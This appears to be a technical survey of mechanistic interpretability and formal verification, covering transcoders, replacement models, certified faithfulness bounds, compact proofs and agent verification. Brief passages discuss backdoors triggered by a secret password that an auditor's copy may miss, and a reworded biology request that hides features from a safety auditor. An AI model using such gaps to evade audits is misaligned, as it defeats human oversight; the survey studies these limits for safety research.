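A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to these numbers. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Individual MLP neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that the model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

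A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate the concepts. It turns the list h at one layer into a much longer list a, most of which is zero, and then rebuilds h from a:

a = φ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂a + b₂ ≈ h.

The function φ sets negative values, and in some versions small positive ones, to zero. Training adjusts the W's and b's to bring ĥ close to h while keeping few entries of a active. Each entry is a *feature*, which researchers or another language model label by reading the passages that activate it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies an autoencoder for GPT-2 that turns 768 numbers into 24,576 features, about 74 of which are active at a time.

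An autoencoder describes the values at one point in the model, but not the calculation that produced them. A *transcoder* imitates the calculation. It uses the same two equations as an autoencoder, but receives an MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied transcoders to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace circuits, which are groups of connected features that together produce a behavior.

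Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the list of numbers entering layer ℓ's transcoder and y(ℓ) is the output of that layer's MLP, then

a(ℓ) = φ(E(ℓ)·x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1, ℓ)·a(1) + D(2, ℓ)·a(2) + ⋯ + D(ℓ, ℓ)·a(ℓ) ≈ y(ℓ).

The matrix E(ℓ) computes the features of layer ℓ, and D(k, ℓ) converts the features of layer k into a contribution to layer ℓ. Replacing y(ℓ) with ŷ(ℓ) at every layer gives the *replacement model*, a complete language model that keeps the original's attention steps.

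### Repairing the copy on one prompt

The replacement model often gives a different answer from the original. Before studying a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a repaired copy for that prompt alone. They run the original and record its attention patterns, its normalization factors (which rescale the numbers between steps) and its MLP outputs. They fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at the recorded values, and add an error term to each copied MLP output:

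e = y − ŷ.

Since ŷ + e = y, every layer of the repaired copy now produces exactly the original's values, and so does the final answer.

Adding the error term guarantees that the copy's output matches the original's, so the match is no evidence that the copy is good. A transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, because the error term would then be the MLP's entire output. The correction also doesn't carry over to other prompts. Suppose an MLP outputs 5.0 on one prompt and its copy outputs 4.6, so the error term is 0.4. On the next prompt, the MLP outputs 2.0 and the copy 3.1. Adding the old error term gives 3.5, which is further from 2.0 than the uncorrected output. Researchers compute new error terms for each prompt, but they have to run the original first, so a corrected copy cannot predict the original's output before the original has run.

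The share of the calculation that the error terms supply is more informative. In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues draw, error terms appear as nodes with no inputs and no interpretation. When the team used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had caused the refusal.

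### How closely copies match without repairs

Without error terms, the largest interpretable replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Agreement on ordinary text is probably higher, because the test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's replacement, even with 30 million features.

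A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the whole copy works. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, in which a layer's copy imitates the original MLP's output, from replacement, in which the complete copy must behave like the original model. Replacement is harder because each layer receives slightly wrong values from earlier layers, and these may be unlike anything in its training data. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier stayed close to its original performance when transcoders replaced only the late layers, but performed worse when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image.

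Some later copies match much better, though in different tests. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a copy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, on sets of 50 prompts. If that rate held independently for every token, the copy would match a whole 100-token answer only about 27% of the time. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes copies that only have to capture how a reasoning model differs from its base model. The best copy disagreed with the reasoning model on 9.2% of next tokens, while the base model disagreed on 39.2%. In *DifFRACT* (2026), replacing all 32 MLPs in an image generator preserved the composition and style of the pictures but changed textures and small objects.

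### The same answer by a different route

A replacement can match every output of the original network and still compute those outputs differently. Olah (2025) compares this to sorting a list, which many algorithms can do with the same result. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers count a transcoder as faithful if its outputs match the original's, and that this test cannot distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same outputs.

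Cross-layer transcoders are particularly prone to matching a model's behavior through a different mechanism, because a feature can skip over layers. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders show a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version combines them into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide steps the original model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose mechanism is known, that the transcoder can rewrite a calculation with several steps as a sum of one-step calculations and still match the model's behavior.

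Researchers can compare mechanisms by changing the same internal value in both networks and checking whether the effects agree. Ameisen and colleagues did this with repaired copies. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The effects then diverged considerably over later layers, especially in size. Olah suggests it might help to train copies to match the original's Jacobian, which describes how each output responds to a small change in each input.

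### Simplified copies on unfamiliar data

Two mechanisms that produce the same outputs on familiar inputs may differ on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in small models they trained on sequences of brackets. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The model had to predict which closing bracket came next, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open.

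The team simplified the second layer's attention with common interpretability methods. One method keeps only the few directions in which the vectors that attention compares vary most on training examples. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original got almost every answer right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplification seems to have preserved coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer detail that the original needs for unfamiliar sequences.

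Another method simplified the copy's attention. Attention normally combines information from several earlier tokens, but the copy used only the one with the highest score. On sequences nested more deeply than those in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the copy did slightly better, so someone who tested only the copy would have overestimated the original.

The team also trained larger models on Java code. Simplified copies matched the original models less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but just as well on more deeply nested Java. The gap was larger for tasks that need precision, such as repeating a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original model on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

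All these models were much smaller than current language models, and the methods were not autoencoders or transcoders. But researchers also fit autoencoders and transcoders to a sample of text, so the same thing could happen to them.

### Proving a limit on the difference

Ladner and Althoff tried to prove how far a copy can differ from the original across a whole range of inputs. They took sentences from Wikipedia that each contained a word with several meanings, and paraphrased the text before that word. The mildest paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym, and the strongest had a language model rewrite the text. At each layer, they recorded the model's values for all the paraphrases and noted the smallest and largest in each position. These limits define a box that contains every recorded list of values.

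An automated attack then searched each box for a point where the copy's 20 strongest features differed most from those for the original sentence. The overlap score is the number of features that appear in both lists, divided by the number that appear in either. The scores for the worst layer of each copy were:

| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, rewritten | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, rewritten |
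|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |

A score of 0.27 means the lists share eight or nine of their 20 features, and 0.05 means they share about two. The paper highlights these scores as falls of 73% and 95%, but they come from the least stable copy.

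Most points in a box do not correspond to any sentence, so the scores don't show that rewording a request would change the features this much. The paper's opening example is a request about how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment, in which replacing "someone" with "somebody" supposedly hides the biological features from a safety auditor. But the features disappeared at a point the attack found inside the box, and the paper does not show that they disappear for the reworded sentence.

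Stable features would not prove that a copy is faithful either. A copy that always showed the same harmless features would have a perfect overlap score whatever the model did. Ladner and Althoff therefore define faithfulness separately. They call a copy *δ-equivalent* to the model at a layer, on a set 𝓗 of possible values, if every h in 𝓗 satisfies

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for an autoencoder, or

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for a transcoder.

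SAE(h) and TC(h) are the copies' outputs, and ‖·‖∞ is the largest difference at any position. A smaller δ means a more faithful copy.

To prove such a bound, the verifier encloses the MLP and the transcoder each in a linear function plus an error interval, then subtracts one from the other. Subtracting before bounding can give a much tighter result. Suppose that for x between −1 and 1, the MLP's output is 3x ± 0.1 and the transcoder's is 2.9x ± 0.2. Each output lies between −3.1 and 3.1, so bounding them separately allows a difference of up to 6.2. Subtracting the formulas first gives 0.1x ± 0.3, which is at most 0.4 in magnitude. The verifier searches for the smallest bound δ it can prove, while an attack searches for the largest actual difference it can find. The best possible δ lies between these two values.

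For the Llama autoencoder at layer 1, the median attack found a difference of 0.055 with one synonym, and the median certified bound was 0.225. In all the models, copies of later layers were less faithful. The attacks also found larger differences at later layers, so a less precise verifier cannot be the only explanation.

### Closer copies with unstable features

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder for layer 6, adding a penalty on the size of the set of possible differences. This cut the certified bound by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also used about 14 features at a time instead of 74.

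The improvement is large, but the bound is still weak. In the runs the paper tabulates, the median bound was about 50, even though the median box extended only 0.69 from its center in any position. Retraining also made the bound worse close to the original sentence, raising the median from about 11 to 30 for boxes that extended only 0.01.

Even after retraining, the verifier could prove for only 2 or 3 of the original sentence's top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the box. A feature counts as kept only if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value. More features may stay in the top 20 than the verifier can prove.

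Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number mainly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. This is reasonable, because a faithful copy should show different features if the model's own calculation changes. But with a bound of 50, the verifier cannot establish how much of the instability comes from the model and how much from the copy.

Each certified bound also covers only one layer. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's box from values recorded at that layer, instead of calculating every value the allowed inputs could produce there. To combine the bounds into a proof about the whole model, they would have to show that every output a layer can produce from its box lies inside the next layer's box. The boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at GPT-2's layer 6.

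### A proved theorem with measured premises

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) proves a theorem in Lean that bounds the error of a whole layered network using the errors of its blocks, but it does not prove the theorem's premises. The theorem assumes that each copied block (a layer with its attention and MLP) differs from the original by at most some εᵢ for every possible input, and that each block has a known Lipschitz constant.

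BlockCert's copies are no simpler than the original. They have the same architecture and weights but are run by a separate program, so the errors come only from numerical differences between the two programs. Andric acknowledges that people would still have to work out what the weights mean.

Each εᵢ is the largest error that Andric measured on a few prompts. The basic test of GPT-2 used two prompts, and the stress test of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, used ten prompts totaling 251 tokens. On those ten prompts, the complete copy of TinyLlama predicted the text almost exactly as well as the original, which is good evidence that the copying worked.

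The estimated Lipschitz constants are also too large to give a useful bound. They range from about 160,000 to 600,000 for the five TinyLlama blocks Andric lists, and the part that covers the MLPs holds only within a limited region. If all 22 blocks had the smallest of these constants, the theorem would allow an error of 0.002 in the first block to grow to more than 10¹⁰⁶ by the last, whereas the largest difference Andric measured inside the model was 2.13.

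Andric says that the certificates are evidence about the tested prompts and not a guarantee for every input. The certificates include hashes of the files, so anyone can repeat the measurements on the same copy. Because the copies perform the same operations on the same weights, someone could try to replace the measured errors with proved limits on rounding, like those Murray used for image classifiers.

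### What a missing feature shows

An auditor who searches a copy for a dangerous mechanism and finds nothing cannot conclude that the original lacks it, because the copy may have failed to reproduce it. Suppose the original behaves normally unless a prompt contains a secret password, and the password never appears in the text used to train the copy. A copy with no feature for the password can reconstruct the original perfectly on all of that text, so training creates no pressure to develop one.

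Mechanisms can also be missing for more ordinary reasons. Ameisen and colleagues note that their copies are too small to have a feature for every concept the model may represent. Because they fix the attention patterns, their graphs often leave out the most important step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed the model copying the letter of the right answer, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. The graphs also show only active features by default. Familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features, and a graph of a confident wrong answer would not show that these features had been switched off.

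A certified δ would make a feature's absence from a transcoder more informative. If the transcoder is δ-equivalent to an MLP, whatever it leaves out can change the MLP's output by at most δ in any position, for every value in the certified set. The auditor would also need to prove that changes of up to δ cannot cause the dangerous behavior. Bounds as large as 50 are far too loose for such a proof.

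### Testing the copy's suggestions on the original

Finding a mechanism in a copy is more useful than failing to find one, because researchers can test it on the original. The copy suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by working out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer separately, then combining them. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 in the original model. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the approximate size but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

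*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that in experiments that alter features, the features belong to the interpretable copy but the answer comes from the original network. In its example, replacing a model's Texas feature with one for California changes the state capital the model names to Sacramento.

These tests are less strict than they sound. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of features together, often by more than switching them off would, and chose the layer where the effect was largest. The experiments also use the same fixed connections as the graph, so the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to appear, and only the later effects really test the graph. In a broader check on 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of switching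 features off. A graph is therefore a good guide to which experiments to try.

Researchers have few better ways to find candidate mechanisms in a large model. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features much easier to interpret than individual neurons, even when they ignored weakly active neurons. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) offers software for drawing the graphs and describes them as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an answer. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups have since replicated and extended the method. A copy used to find candidates does not have to be faithful everywhere, because a well-designed experiment on the original should show when a suggested mechanism is missing there.

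## Can interpretability yield a proof or a program for the network itself?

A proof about an interpretable copy still has to transfer to the original network. Some researchers avoid this step by using their understanding of a network to write a proof about its actual weights. Others extract a program that could run in the network's place. So far, both approaches have worked only on small networks.

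### A proof guided by an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. For lists of 20 numbers instead of four, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

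A *compact proof* needs far less computation because it uses an explanation of how the network works. It consists of a program that calculates a number b from the weights of any network of this type, and a mathematical argument, written once, that b never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network's weights then proves that that network's accuracy is at least b. If the explanation is wrong, the proof is still valid, but b is low.

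The explanation here is that the network attends more to larger numbers and then copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. Given 3, 10, 9, 5, the network puts about 77% of its attention on 10 and 22% on 9, so it outputs 10.

The proof assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. For example, a number's position in the list slightly affects how much attention it gets. The explanation leaves this effect out as unimportant, so the proof has to assume it always does as much harm as possible.

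Gross and colleagues first reduced the number of lists to check. Attention computes a weighted average, and an average is most extreme when all the weight is on an extreme value. A more careful version of this argument shows that it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover 7, 30, 12, 5, the proof checks lists such as 7, 30, 7, 5 and 12, 30, 12, 5. Cheaper proofs avoid going through every combination of three numbers, but they prove much less:

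| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid combinations of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because their proofs combine worst cases differently. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on y. When y is 1, the first part is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. When y is 2, the first part is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. The sum is never below 9, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 + (−1) = −1, because it uses y = 1 for the first part and y = 2 for the second. If the proof first moves the second part's average for each y into the first part, the first part is always 10 and the remainder is at least −1, which gives the correct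 minimum of 9. This helps only when the second part depends mostly on y, and the explanation shows where it does.

### Why small unexplained errors accumulate

The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices. The product is very close to one simple pattern, which is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would save work and introduce only a small error per matrix, but the proof must then allow for the worst way in which the four errors could combine.

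As a rough illustration, suppose each of four matrices has a main part of size 10 and a leftover of size 1. The product of the main parts has size 10⁴ = 10,000, but the product of the whole matrices could be as large as 11⁴ = 14,641, so leftovers of 10% can produce an error of up to 46%. In the real networks, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy that could be proved was too low to be useful.

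Multiplying out the full matrices shows that the errors mostly cancel, but the proof was meant to avoid that calculation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't grow from layer to layer. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of worst-case ones, which would give up the guarantee.

The method scales better to more inputs than to more complicated networks. For lists of 20 numbers, the proof that checks three different numbers still establishes an average accuracy of 88.4%, in under two minutes. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two later studies that use compact proofs, but says that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

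Gross and colleagues also see compact proofs as a good test of explanations produced by other methods. Interpretability researchers have sometimes published contradictory explanations of the same model. Compact proofs offer a way to compare them, because a better explanation should allow a proof of higher accuracy with the same amount of computation. In partial support of this, Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of the same type, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

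The proof is about the weights of the network that someone would deploy, so there is no copy to compare with the original. However, the theorem assumes real-number arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave the rounding errors of floating-point arithmetic to future work. Running every input on the deployed system would avoid this gap, as long as the system always rounds the same way.

### Circuits that provably agree with the network

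Researchers who look for a circuit usually set the rest of the network to zero or to average values, then check on sample inputs that the output hardly changes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a neural network verifier to check this for every input in a region Z. With the rest of the network fixed, they require that

|f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z,

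where f(z) is the network's output and f_C(z) is the circuit's.

Verifiers normally analyze one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into a larger network that takes one input and produces both outputs. The verifier then bounds the difference. The search starts with the whole network and tries removing each part in turn, leaving it out only if the verifier can still prove the bound. The team compared these circuits with ones that they had checked only on sample images:

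| Task | Parts in the network | Sampled circuit: average parts | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Certified circuit: average parts | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

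Certification adds only a few parts to a circuit. But the comparison is a little unfair to sampling, because the sampled circuits were checked on just three images each and on no altered versions of them. More thorough sampling would probably have produced more robust circuits.

Each circuit is also certified only for inputs very close to three images. For digits, each pixel could change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, the average certified circuit contained 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so it barely simplified the network. The main test for digits also allows the circuit's score for the correct digit to differ from the network's by up to 2, which can be enough for the circuit to choose a different digit.

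Fixing the rest of the network at zero is arbitrary, so Hadad and colleagues define a second requirement. The circuit's output must stay within δ of the network's for any values of the other parts that some input in the region could produce. Depending on the task, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by setting the other parts to zero or to average values met this requirement, while the certified circuits met it by construction.

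A circuit should also contain nothing unnecessary, but "unnecessary" is hard to define. Consider a network with two input bits, x₁ and x₂, that combines the outputs of its parts with ⊕, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Part A outputs x₂, parts B and C both output x₁, and parts D and E both output x₁ ⊕ x₂. B and C cancel, as do D and E, so the network always outputs x₂. The circuit made of A, B and C also outputs x₂. Removing any one of its parts makes it give wrong answers, but removing both B and C leaves A, which is correct on its own.

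Hadad and colleagues prove that removing parts one at a time avoids this problem if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also give conditions under which certified circuits have this property. Even then, the result may not be unique. B and D together also give x₂, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither part can be removed. So A alone and the pair B and D are both minimal faithful circuits, but they describe different calculations.

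These certificates help someone who deploys the full network, because if the circuit has a property with a margin larger than δ, the network has it too throughout the certified region. The usual caveat about verifiers and rounding applies. The largest of the four networks has about 273,000 weights, far fewer than a language model has.

### Programs extracted from ordinary transformers

RASP is a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. One operation selects earlier positions in the text, another combines values from the selected positions, and a third transforms the value at each position. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates trained transformers into a version of this language and proves that the translation is exact if linear operations can replace the network's normalization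 steps.

The exact translation is far too long to read. It has 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string. Huang and colleagues therefore remove lines and replace learned matrices with simple standard ones where this barely changes the answers. This reduced the translation of that network to three lines, which count how often each character occurs and choose the most frequent one.

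The paper scores the short program by its *match accuracy*, the share of random test inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network at every position that counts. It treats 90% as success. The networks had trained on inputs of up to about 50 symbols, and the test inputs had up to 150.

Whether a network yielded a program depended mainly on whether it still worked on the longer inputs. Networks for eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, including sorting and copying, worked on them, and all eight yielded programs. The other three did neither. Networks for 14 of 17 formal languages, such as strings of properly nested brackets, also worked on longer inputs, and nine of those 14 yielded programs. The networks for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep yielded programs, but the one for depth 3 did not, because its normalization could not be made linear.

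The short programs are convincing as explanations, but the theorem covers only the long translation. A program that barely reaches the threshold gives a different output from the network on one random input in ten. A proof about such a program therefore provides little assurance about how the deployed network behaves on rare inputs. Match accuracy also doesn't measure correctness, since a program that copied all the network's mistakes would score 100%.

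### Networks designed to be read as code

Extracting a program is easier if the network can only perform operations that translate directly into code. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a transformer in which each attention head ends up picking a single position and each small MLP takes only two numbers as input. During training, the network can mix several options, but the mixture gradually narrows to one. After training, statistical tests identify what each attention head picks, and a search program finds a formula for each MLP.

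One network outputs 1 when the current bit a differs from the previous bit b. With coefficients rounded to two decimals, the extracted program is

v = 3.57(a − 0.41)(b − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17a + 0.17b.

This gives about 0.006 for two zeros, 0.995 for different bits and −0.014 for two ones, which round to the correct answers. Because the program uses only two bits at a time, checking these cases proves it correct for sequences of any length.

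The extracted programs scored 100%, to the nearest percent, on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. They scored 99% on binary addition, 98% on balanced brackets and 67% on division by 3. They scored 2% on a physics task called "magnetic". These scores measure the program's agreement with the correct answers, whereas match accuracy measures its agreement with the network.

A program can score well on tests and still contain errors. *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) examines an earlier design whose trained networks translate into Python. One program labels each number in a list with how often it occurs. It got every answer right on a random test set, but when given seven copies of 4, it answered six. Its code shows that it counted all seven correctly but could not output a number above six, because no training example had needed a seven.

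A second network of the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs. A uniform random sample of 2,000 inputs would miss all 42 about 78% of the time. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts, five retrained networks answered every possible input correctly.

The usual way of scoring also made some programs look much better than they were. It gives credit for each correct symbol, even if the complete answer is wrong:

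| Task | Correct symbols | Correct complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 75% | 3% |
| Ranking numbers by frequency | 83% | 16% |
| Addition with a letter marking each digit | 92% | 40% |

Extraction can also lose accuracy. Partway through training, when one addition network was still mixing options, it got 90.50% of complete answers right. The program extracted from it then got 14.16% right.

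Code can also be readable without anyone understanding it. Each frequency-ranking program has over 2,000 lines. Lee and colleagues could trace particular mistakes, usually to a correct count that pushed the final choice toward a wrong answer, but could not work out the whole algorithm.

### Deploying the program

If someone deploys the extracted program and discards the network, it no longer matters whether the two agree. Proofs and tests of the program then apply to the deployed system, and the remaining questions are the same as for other software.

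Someone who deploys the program instead of the network needs evidence about the program. The addition network's score of 90.50% would be useless to them. Lee and colleagues ran their exhaustive check of the counting task on the retrained networks, so anyone planning to use the Python version would need to repeat the check on that version. This is easy with 335,922 short inputs. For a harder counting task, an automatic solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven and did not finish length eight within eight hours, so the team instead ran the program on every input of length eight.

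However, people could have written most of these programs themselves. Counting how often a number occurs, for example, takes one line of Python. Nobody has extracted a complete program from a large language model, and Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program. They suggest that such models may contain small programs for particular tasks. Anyone who found one would still have to deploy the network, and would again need to check whether the program matches it.

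### When does a network follow an algorithm?

Like a replacement network, an extracted program can match the original's outputs and still compute them differently. For a task about a spring, Zhang and colleagues' network normally learned the rule

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ.

Without access to the two most recent outputs, the network learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁ instead. Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second, so outputs alone cannot show which one a network uses. Changing the stored value of yₜ₋₁ can distinguish them, because only the first rule depends on it directly.

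*Causal abstraction* turns this idea into a definition. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if someone can divide the network's internal values into groups and match each group to a variable in the algorithm, so that changing a group has the same effect as changing its variable. Many interpretability researchers use this test to justify claims about how a network works.

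In 2025 Sutter and colleagues raised a serious objection by proving that, under fairly mild assumptions, almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. They even found perfect matches for language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

Suppose, for example, that a network stores two input bits unchanged in its first layer and compares them in its second. Someone claims that the first layer already computes whether the bits differ, and defines a mapping that labels the stored bits "different" or "same". To change the label, the mapping keeps the first bit and flips the second, and the network's answer changes exactly as the claimed algorithm predicts. The match is perfect even though the first layer only stores the bits, because the mapping does the comparison.

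One reply is to allow only linear mappings, as most researchers already do. This rules out the example, because no linear function can tell whether two bits differ. But a researcher who allows only linear mappings may miss a real mechanism if the network stores some information nonlinearly.

Another reply is to count the complexity of the mapping against the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a network is already a causal model of itself, so a highly complex abstraction of it has little point. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of simplicity. Compact proofs offer a practical one, because a mapping that does most of the calculation would make the proof longer. A false account of the weights would lower the accuracy that the proof guarantees.

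The objection matters less to someone who only wants to know what a deployed network will output. If the algorithm and the network provably give the same output for every allowed input, theorems about the algorithm's outputs also hold for the network, however contrived the mapping between their internal steps. The objection matters more when researchers have checked the match only on a sample and then use the algorithm to predict the network's outputs on other inputs, because a flexible mapping can fit the sample even if the network works differently. Huang and colleagues' exact translation avoids this problem because its mapping is linear and determined by the network's weights. But nobody can read a 16-million-line translation, and the three-line version has only been tested on samples.

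## Can a simpler model of an LLM agent be verified in its place?

An agent's behavior over many steps depends on its language model, its tools and whatever it is working on, and nobody can prove much about all of these together. Researchers therefore build small models of agents' behavior, usually Markov chains, and verify those instead.

The idea is older than LLM agents. In 2018 Bastani and others trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that played simple games. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, which makes it easy to analyze, and the researchers proved that one of their trees never loses a toy version of Pong. The tree can also be used in place of the network, as an extracted program can. A Markov chain can't do an LLM agent's work, so a proof about the chain is useful only if the chain matches the agent.

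### Asking the LLM in every state

The most exact method works when the agent acts in a small, fully known world. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, start from a Markov decision process, which lists the world's states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes. One of their worlds is Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid of ice with four holes. The agent starts in one corner and must cross to the opposite one, but it moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side.

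Their tool describes the starting cell to the LLM and prompts it for a move. A parser turns the answer into an action, and the tool adds to the model every cell that this action could lead to, with its probability. It repeats this for each new cell until no new ones appear. The LLM has then chosen an action in every cell it can reach, so the result is a Markov chain. Storm, a program that analyzes such chains, calculates the exact probability that the agent falls into a hole.

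For four of the five small open models tested, the probability of falling into a hole was between 96% and 98%, compared with 18% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, a Mistral model, never falls in. Its chain contains only four cells, which on this map is possible only if the model answers "up" in all of them. This result is correct, but the model just slides back and forth along the top edge and never reaches the goal.

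The chain describes the LLM together with its prompt and parser. In a taxi world, the smallest DeepSeek model never ran out of fuel, but two of its answers were invalid. When the parser can't find a valid action, it uses a default, which may partly explain why the taxi never ran out of fuel.

Storm's result also depends on the LLM giving the same answer every time, which the team ensures by fixing the random seed. Suppose that in one cell a deployed LLM answers "left" 90% of the time and "down" 10% of the time, and "down" leads into a hole. With a fixed seed, the chain contains only one of these answers. If that is "left", the chain omits the deployed agent's 10% chance of falling in. Including both answers would require the LLM's token probabilities, which the software the team used to run the models did not provide.

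### What "memoryless" excludes

An agent is memoryless if its action depends only on the current state. In these experiments, each prompt contains only the task and the current state. This setup excludes much of what makes LLM agents useful, such as following a plan they made earlier, rereading a tool's output or avoiding a command that has already failed. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) instead defines the state of an LLM agent as its whole interaction history.

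In principle, the same tool could treat each history as a state, but there would be far too many histories. If every step can have ten results, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps. The largest chain that Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb built has 691 states and took about 11 minutes. The 17 states of Frozen Lake took more than four hours with the DeepSeek model, which reasons before it answers.

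### Learning a chain from recorded runs

Another approach is to estimate a chain from recordings of the agent at work. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses such a chain to predict danger while an agent is running.

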